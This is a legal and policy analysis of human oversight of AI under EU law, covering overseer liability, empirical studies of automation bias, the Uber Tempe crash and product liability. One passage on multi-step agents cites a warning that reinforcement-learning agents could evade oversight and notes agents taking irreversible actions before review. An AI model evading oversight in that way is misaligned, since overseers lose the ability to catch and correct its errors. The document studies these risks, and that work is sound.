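A clinician with formal authority to override the software may still be afraid to do so. Suppose a clinician recalls so many low-scoring patients that the clinic runs out of appointments, and a manager moves the clinician to a less desirable job. The hospital may have breached Article 26 if its overseers no longer have real authority, but the Act does not expressly prohibit penalising someone for an override. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which does little to protect a clinician who has only disagreed with a score.

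The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame when the system fails. The abilities listed in Article 14 could make this more likely. After a missed tumour, the company could point to its warning about automation bias, the hospital to its training course, and both to the override button. The clinician would then appear to be at fault, having had everything the law required.

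The same provisions could also help the clinician. If the hospital provided no training, or the company hid a known weakness, the clinician could cite that breach to argue that the hospital or the company was at fault instead. The success of this argument would depend largely on whether the clinician could get the evidence, since the company and the hospital hold most of the records.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states should by now have implemented, treats overseers better. Only humans may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end the worker's contract or make any other decision that harms the worker to a similar degree. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override such decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse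 treatment for doing their job.

The directive also deals with patterns that a reviewer of single cases might miss. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and, for the most serious ones, a review.

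These rules do not guarantee careful decisions. An employee who "takes" a decision to suspend a driver might spend ten seconds confirming the software's recommendation, and the directive sets no minimum review time. But an employee who reviews the recommendation properly and disagrees with it has legal protection, which the AI Act does not expressly give to clinicians or loan officers. The AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a national parliament could extend similar protection to clinicians and loan officers.

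### AI agents that take many steps

Article 14 is easiest to apply when a system produces a result and a person checks it. AI agents, as Nannini and colleagues describe them, instead break a goal into smaller tasks, use tools such as email and databases, and carry out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time. The Act does not define agents, but it covers them if they meet its general definition of an AI system. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, without adding any oversight duties.

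Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen 600 job applicants, rank them, book interviews and send rejections. Nannini and colleagues classify this kind of agent as high-risk. If the agent takes five steps for each applicant, an overseer who spent ten seconds on every step would need more than eight hours to review them all. The employer would lose much of the time it hoped to save, and the overseer would probably start approving steps without reading them. Checking only the final shortlist would be quicker, but by then the agent might already have sent the rejections.

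This makes several of the abilities in Article 14 difficult to provide. An overseer can reverse a ranking but not an email that has already been sent. The stop function must bring the system to a "safe state", but it is unclear what that means when the agent has rejected 300 people and not yet assessed the rest. The overseer must also understand the system's limits, which is harder if the agent adapts its behaviour while in use, because the overseer's training may be out of date six months later.

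Nannini and colleagues call this change in behaviour runtime drift. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. No court has yet tested this legal interpretation, but it is reasonable, because people can hardly monitor a system effectively if they cannot tell that it has changed. Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could evade oversight.

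The flexible wording of Article 14 may help here. A provider could let the agent read and rank applications freely but block irreversible actions, such as rejections, until a person has reviewed them. The overseer would then have fewer checks to make and better reason to take each one seriously. They would still need enough time to consider each applicant, and the Act does not specify how much.

A provider cannot avoid these duties by splitting the agent into small tools and calling each one a narrow procedural task. According to Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines rule out the Article 6(3) exemptions when a system is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone.

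An employer can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, as Data Protection Report notes. It then has to design the oversight as well as assign someone to carry it out. If the employer has turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must normally provide technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term could be legally responsible for the oversight of an agent whose inner workings it has no right to examine.

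## Whether human overseers can do what the law expects

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make it possible for an overseer to notice faults and override results. Studies in hiring, lending and medicine have tested whether people actually notice the faults. The official investigation of a fatal crash in Arizona shows, second by second, how an overseer failed to step in.

### What oversight needs and where it fails

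Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The power must be real, which excludes "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button or objections that the workplace ignores by default. The knowledge can be incomplete, so a clinician need not know how the software calculates a score. An employer can take away an overseer's self-control by making the job too dull, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of vehicles.

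These conditions come from argument and a review of earlier research, which don't establish how often real overseers meet them. Chiodo and colleagues advised startups on ethics between 2020 and 2022 and noted what went wrong with human oversight. They then compared their notes with the literature and sorted the failures into five categories.

| Category | Typical failures | How it might look in the hospital |
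|---|---|---|
| Machine | Biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | The software gives one kind of tumour a low score |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power, late warnings, unrealistic expectations | The clinician has 120 scans to read in a day |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, a confusing screen, poor training | The screen shows a score but not the area it relates to |
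| Human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The clinician has a doubt but signs "clear" |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, social or workplace pressure | A waiting-time target leaves no time for second looks |

The likely failures depend on the human's role. Someone who can only let a process run or stop it has little to do, so Chiodo and colleagues expect automation bias, tiredness and reluctance to stop the process. Where the human makes one decision at the end, oversight depends on what the screen shows and how long the person has to respond. Where the human and the system interact repeatedly, tiredness and bias can build up, and it may become unclear who is supposed to check what.

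Chiodo and colleagues base these links on reasoning rather than on counts of failures in each setup. The categories also overlap. If a clinician misses a tumour on the 110th scan of the day, an investigator could attribute it to fatigue, a human failure that points towards the clinician, or to workload, a workflow failure that points towards the hospital. In one of the paper's examples, two firearms got through an automated security scan at a sports stadium. This was blamed on "human error", though Chiodo and colleagues think better integration of staff and scanner could have prevented it.

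### The evidence up to 2024

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green published an influential critique of laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Wilson and colleagues, these laws assume that people can provide this oversight, but Green found no empirical evidence that they can. He also argued that such laws make matters worse by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability by pointing to the person who approved the results. Sterz and colleagues report that Green examined 41 policy documents and wanted evidence that people could oversee a system before anyone relied on them to do so. Under that approach, the hospital would have to show that its clinicians catch the software's mistakes before giving them that responsibility.

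Two years later Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together led to losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

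Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose clinicians alone read 80% of scans correctly, the software alone 90%, and the two together 86%. The combination does worse than the software alone, but patients are still better off than before the hospital bought the software. Oversight is also often meant to prevent rare but serious mistakes, which barely affect average accuracy. A hospital might accept a slightly lower rate of correct readings if its clinicians reliably caught the rare mistakes that would kill someone.

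### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on people who oversee AI in their own field, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, while the "fair" ones did not.

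The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

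Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. When they used the fair models, they no longer favoured women but were still biased by nationality. The generic models favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination, as the professionals who used these models discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, although the researchers had told them that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for Article 14, which relies heavily on making overseers aware of a similar weakness. But the professionals also tended to disregard the models' advice, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared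 with 50% by chance. Although most of them mostly ignored the model, it was still enough to turn a preference for women into discrimination against women.

The payments complicate this result. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, whichever kind they had, so anyone who overrode a generic model to be fair was likely to earn less. The sums were small, with bankers receiving €4.40 on average, and nobody got or lost a job. A real recruiter would also see a CV and perhaps talk to the candidate. But employers reward recruiters for finding people who perform well, so the conflict between pay and fairness is realistic.

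In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants described a similar conflict. They put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to override but lacked fitting intentions, at least if their role was to prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. This advice seems right because, as in *Bridges*, a small bias shows up only across many decisions.

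However, guidance on overriding the software's recommendations would be hard to write. A provider might define fairness by a statistical measure, such as equal selection rates for men and women, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer would have to apply EU non-discrimination law. They also argue that courts applying this law have relied less on statistics than on context and intuition. A recruiter who departs from a recommendation may therefore have no way to tell whether they are correcting the software or introducing a bias.

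### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments can often compare a decision with a known right answer. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

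| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the training and authority to reject a wrong suggestion. They could see the image and choose any rating, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and the radiologists were not using a deployed tool. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

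*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (this probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold). Wrong advice left the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice, and overseers affected in this way are a poor safeguard against the AI's errors.

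One common remedy is to show the clinician how the AI reached its answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested this with rare blood diseases. Physicians made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again, then saw the model's reasoning and tried a third time. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not help. The odds ratio for the second attempt was about 46, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 5,868. The study is therefore good evidence that biased answers did harm, but it gives almost no indication of how much. It suggests that a provider cannot rely on showing the AI's reasoning to make oversight effective.

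### Where review helped

Human oversight worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of these, and the combination led to fewer errors overall.

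Much of the difference from the mammogram study is probably due to the kind of mistake. AMIE might assume a patient's sex or mention a feature that was not in the heart scan report, and a cardiologist could check either against the file. AMIE also tended to correct itself when a cardiologist asked about the hallucination. But how suspicious a shadow on a mammogram looks is a matter of judgement that the file cannot settle. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

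Preparation may also matter. In an earlier trial based on written cases, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that later studies found larger benefits where doctors had training in AI or worked with the model in a collaborative process. These studies also used different tasks, so training may not fully explain the difference. The copilot trial found signs of overreliance.

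Software can also decide which cases need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software lists possible answers, with, say, a 95% probability that the right one is included. If the list has only one answer, the software adopts it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could give any answer. But the method improves accuracy by limiting the overseer's power. In the remaining 5% of cases, the right answer is not on the list, so the overseer cannot choose it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, so a hospital that used this method for its scans would need to let clinicians go outside the list, and might then lose some of the accuracy.

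### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents often have to approve actions one at a time, such as editing a file or sending a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how this affects their attention. Many users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced software developers also take shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

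One problem is that an AI agent's overseer is usually also its user. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip wants the trip booked, and every request for approval delays it. Reading scans is a clinician's job, whereas the agent's user has to supervise the work while waiting for it, so fitting intentions are harder for the user to maintain.

Mitchell and colleagues also think that people get worse at oversight the longer they do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they will need when it fails. A developer who has approved an agent's code for a year may know the code less well than one who wrote it. Developers of agents may also train new versions on users' approvals, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful user would have stopped.

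The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include pausing the agent at important points in its work, rotating the people who oversee it and teaching them to recognise fatigue. They base these proposals on earlier research on automation and did not test them on agents. Extra pauses could easily backfire if overseers click through them without checking the agent's work, which is a reason to keep them for irreversible actions.

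### From experiments to work under a legal duty

Unlike a participant in an experiment, a clinician who follows bad advice may lose a job or face a lawsuit, and it is hard to predict how that affects the clinician's decisions. Fear of liability could make the clinician read each scan more carefully, or it could make the clinician follow the software, because a missed tumour is easier to defend if the software missed it too. None of these experiments compared participants who faced legal liability with participants who did not, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

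These studies may also make mistakes easier to notice than at work. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. Anyone who used such a product daily would soon learn to distrust it, but someone overseeing software that fails once in several thousand cases gets almost no practice at catching failures. Research on automation has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's test driver in Arizona had a legal duty to take care on the road while overseeing a system that rarely failed.

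### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and an inward-facing camera.

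| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and holds back its brakes for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
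| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real hazards. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

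The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's own braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, Volvo's warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's.

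Vasquez had looked down for about 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction by a personal phone as the probable cause.

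Chiodo and colleagues use the crash as their main example of failed oversight, and list fatigue and insufficient reaction time among its causes. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. Whether the operator had enough time to react depends on how one understands her job. The alert came far too late for someone waiting for it, but Uber had told its operators to watch the road constantly, and someone doing that would have had time. Chiodo and colleagues also class the setup as trivial monitoring, which is doubtful because Vasquez could have steered around Herzberg as well as stopped the car.

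But people are bad at constant monitoring. The NTSB says research has consistently found this, and it calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars but removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

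Uber had reason to expect the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Its cameras could have shown how common this was, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. The test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

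Vasquez had duties under both Uber's rules and Arizona law. Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone, and state law required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians and banned them from watching video while driving. These duties were not enough to keep Vasquez watching the road, though one crash can't show how well such duties work in general.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reports that the family's lawyer did not disclose the terms. By then, Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May.

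The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. Sheila Polk (2019), that county's attorney, concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to the first office, which no longer had a conflict once she had ruled out charges against Uber.

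Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez's lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying the programme was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging app on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting Vasquez in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

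Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form", and that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez. The first claim is wrong, since Uber settled the family's claim over the death and lost its permission to test in Arizona. The settlement also means that the second claim is right only about criminal liability. No court found Uber at fault, however, and because the settlement's terms are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it reflected Uber's share of the blame.

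### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from the history of aviation, where investigators and courts still concentrated on the pilot as autopilots took over more of the flying. Similarly, people blamed the operators for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although their control panel had not shown them the actual state of the reactor.

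Tempe is a harder case than Three Mile Island because Vasquez could see the road. The NTSB's findings imply that Vasquez had the power to prevent the crash and could have known enough to do so. It is less clear whether Vasquez had self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense. Playing a television programme is a choice, but most people's attention would eventually drift from a dull monitoring task. Someone who thinks a moral crumple zone requires an innocent operator would say that Vasquez was not in one.

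That standard is too strict. Elish is concerned with blame that is out of proportion to control, and someone who deserves some blame can still receive other people's share. Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. She controlled where she looked, but Uber controlled how many people sat in the car, whether the Volvo's brakes worked, when the alert sounded and whether anyone checked the recordings.

An overseer's failure is also much easier to prove than a company's. The camera recorded Vasquez looking down, but the decision to use one operator instead of two looked like ordinary management until the NTSB examined it. Similarly, if the hospital's log showed that the clinician spent four seconds on the scan with the missed tumour, it would be strong evidence against the clinician. If the clinician spent four seconds on every scan that month, the log would also be evidence against the managers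 who could have read it.

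## Compensation under EU law when oversight fails

A victim does not have to base a claim on an overseer's mistake, even though that is often the easiest failure to prove. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose the company launches its scan software in March 2027, a clinician at an EU hospital uses it and misses the tumour, and the patient makes a claim. The 1985 rules would govern the claim only if the company had launched the software before 9 December 2026 and neither an update nor the software's own learning had since changed it so much that it counted as a new product.

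### Whom the patient can sue

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines "product" to include software. According to its recitals, this applies whether a hospital installs the software or uses it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The provider is therefore the obvious defendant.

If the company objects that a cancer score is only information, which the recitals do not treat as a product, the objection should fail. The patient's complaint is about how the software calculates its scores, and the recitals accept that software can cause damage when it runs. This distinguishes the claim from *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, in which the CJEU ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

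The patient may have a choice of defendants. If another firm's AI model made the software defective, each firm is liable for the whole loss. If a liable company is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer of its product or its authorised representative. Volunteers who publish free, open-source code outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for the code's defects.

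A hospital that only uses the software is not on the list of possible defendants, and neither is the clinician. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it had built the software for its own use, even with public money. It could also become one by substantially modifying the software, for instance by retraining it to look for a different cancer. Moving the threshold within a range the company had allowed for in its risk assessment would probably not count as a substantial modification.

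### What makes the software defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A single missed tumour does not prove that tumour-detection software is defective. If the company truthfully states that the software finds 94% of tumours, the public cannot expect it to find them all. The release of a better version does not make the old one defective either. A patient would have a stronger case if they showed a pattern, such as a much lower detection rate for one kind of tumour.

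A court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. Cancer-detection software is similar, except that a clinician also checks the scan. The company could argue that the software is safe when used with a clinician, even if it would not be safe alone, but this argument depends on the clinician having time to check the scan.

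### Relying on an overseer with too little time

The directive does not mention overseers, and no court has applied it yet, so whether a design that relies on constant human attention is defective depends on the general test. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product. Under the recitals, this includes some kinds of misuse, such as a machine operator's foreseeable lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A message telling clinicians to study every scan would therefore not be enough if the design is safe only when they never get tired.

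The patient has the strongest argument if the software's design itself limits the clinician's time to review a result. For example, the software might send out each result after ten seconds unless the clinician stops it. The hospital could not solve that problem by hiring more staff. The alert in Uber's test car had a similar flaw, because it sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The argument is harder if the hospital sets the workload, because the company could say that its software is safe at 60 scans a day and that the hospital chose 120. But if the company advertised the software as a way to read 120 scans a day, it presented the unsafe use as normal. The patient's case is much weaker if the instructions set a limit of 60 and the company had no reason to think that hospitals ignored it, because the court must also consider the instructions.

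Many cases will fall between these two. For example, the company might receive usage data showing that clinicians at most hospitals spend four seconds on a low-scoring scan. A manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control of it, and the court can consider the product's safety up until that control ends, so the company could not rely only on what it had expected at launch.

It is hard to call a design safe if it needs more attention than trained people can give, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. This weakens the company's possible reply that the public expects more concentration from a clinician than from a machine operator, though the reply has some merit.

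A manufacturer also has a "development risk" defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be difficult to use here, because Bainbridge described the problems of supervising automated systems in 1983.

### Evidence and presumptions

Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence. It may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can order it to present them in an easily understood form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

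However, the directive requires disclosure only from the parties to the case and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the company, the hospital is a third party. Yet the hospital probably holds the records of how many scans the clinician read that day and how long each one took, unless it has already deleted them.

The directive also contains five presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

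| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How it might look in the scan case |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | Defect | It withholds its test results for one kind of tumour |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The clinician has no way to override a score |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The software scores every scan 0 for a whole day |
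| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | The software tends to miss one kind of tumour, and the patient had that kind |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | An expert finds a pattern of misses but cannot explain it |

The presumption about safety rules connects the AI Act to compensation. Article 14 is meant to protect health, so a system that people cannot oversee effectively should be presumed defective unless the company proves otherwise. The patient could not use Article 14 in this way until August 2028, when it starts to apply to such software. Even then, the presumption depends on a fault in the product, so it would not arise against the company if a hospital breached Article 26 by giving its clinicians too little support.

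The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult may be more useful in the meantime. The recitals list machine learning and innovative medical devices among the factors that can make proof difficult, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The company could still rebut a presumption of causation by showing, for example, that the tumour was already untreatable when the clinician read the first scan.

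If the claim succeeds, the company must pay for the patient's material losses, such as extra treatment and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The patient must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

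### Why the overseer's mistake is no defence

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a third party's act or omission also helped cause the damage. If the patient's loss is €200,000 and a court considers the hospital and the clinician 70% responsible, the company still owes the patient the full amount. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the rule fits a careless clinician at least as well.

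This makes it much harder for a company to use the overseer as a moral crumple zone when a victim claims compensation. But Article 13 applies only if a defect was one of the causes. If the software scored the scan 92 out of 100 and the clinician signed it off as clear anyway, the company could reasonably argue that the software worked properly. Because the company can no longer ask for a reduction in liability, it has more reason to argue that there was no defect.

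Article 13 also doesn't protect the overseer or the hospital from eventually having to pay. The directive leaves national rules on contribution in place, so the company might pay the patient €200,000 and then claim €140,000 from the hospital. Its contract with the hospital might require the hospital to repay the full amount. The directive bars contract terms that limit what the company owes the patient, but not terms that pass the cost to another business. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this kind of transfer in the UK.

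The position is different when the overseer is the victim. If a factory worker supervising a robot arm looks away and is injured, the worker could argue that the design was defective because the manufacturer should have expected people to lose concentration. The manufacturer could argue that the worker was at fault for the same lapse, and Article 13 lets a court reduce the compensation for that reason. The court would have to decide whether a lapse that the manufacturer should have planned for was also the worker's fault.

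### Which countries have implemented the directive

Member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's new law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

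A patient in a country that misses the deadline for implementing the directive can't rely on it directly against a private company, because a directive binds states. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that did not help, the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the loss caused by its delay.

The directive generally prohibits member states from giving victims more or less protection than it provides, but national laws will still differ in some respects. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption about excessive difficulty. That wording would help patients who cannot explain what went wrong inside an AI system, but the directive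 does not expressly allow it, so manufacturers may challenge it in court.

### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased CV-sorting tool therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the tool is defective.

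These claims, and most claims against deployers, fall under other laws. To win compensation from the hospital, the patient would usually have to prove under national law that the hospital or its clinician was careless.

| Victim | Product Liability Directive | GDPR Article 82 | National fault law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a missed tumour | Against the company, if the software was defective | Only if a GDPR breach caused the harm | Against anyone whose carelessness caused the harm |
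| Applicant refused a loan | No | Against the bank, if a GDPR breach caused the loss | Depends on the country, since many limit claims for purely economic loss |
| Business whose files an AI agent deletes | No | No | Possibly, if someone was at fault |

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. They can claim against the controller, such as the bank, or a processor that handles data for it. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach. The damage can include distress and does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

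A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU ruled in *juris* (2024) that blaming an employee is not enough. An overseer's mistake is therefore a poor defence for the deployer here, much as it is for a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

Suppose a platform's software unlawfully suspends a driver for two weeks without meaningful human involvement, and the driver normally earns €700 a week. The driver could claim €1,400 if a proper review would have kept the account open. If a careful reviewer would have suspended the account anyway, it is much harder to say that the breach caused the loss.

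If a human reviewed the case properly but made an honest mistake, Article 22 would not apply, and the driver would have to find another breach, such as the use of inaccurate data. So adding a reviewer can remove both a route to compensation and the right to have the decision looked at again. This makes sense if the reviewer catches most of the software's mistakes, but it doesn't help the drivers whose cases the reviewer gets wrong.

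### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It left each country to define fault and decide which losses victims could recover. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped with claims against deployers, which it called "users", and with claims for discrimination or purely economic loss where national law allowed them.

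Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the victim had sued anyone. It could also have ordered disclosure from a business outside the case if the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. The patient suing the software company could therefore have asked for the hospital's logs. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

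Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. For this, three conditions had to be met:

- the defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output or the failure to produce one;
- the claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, led to the damage.

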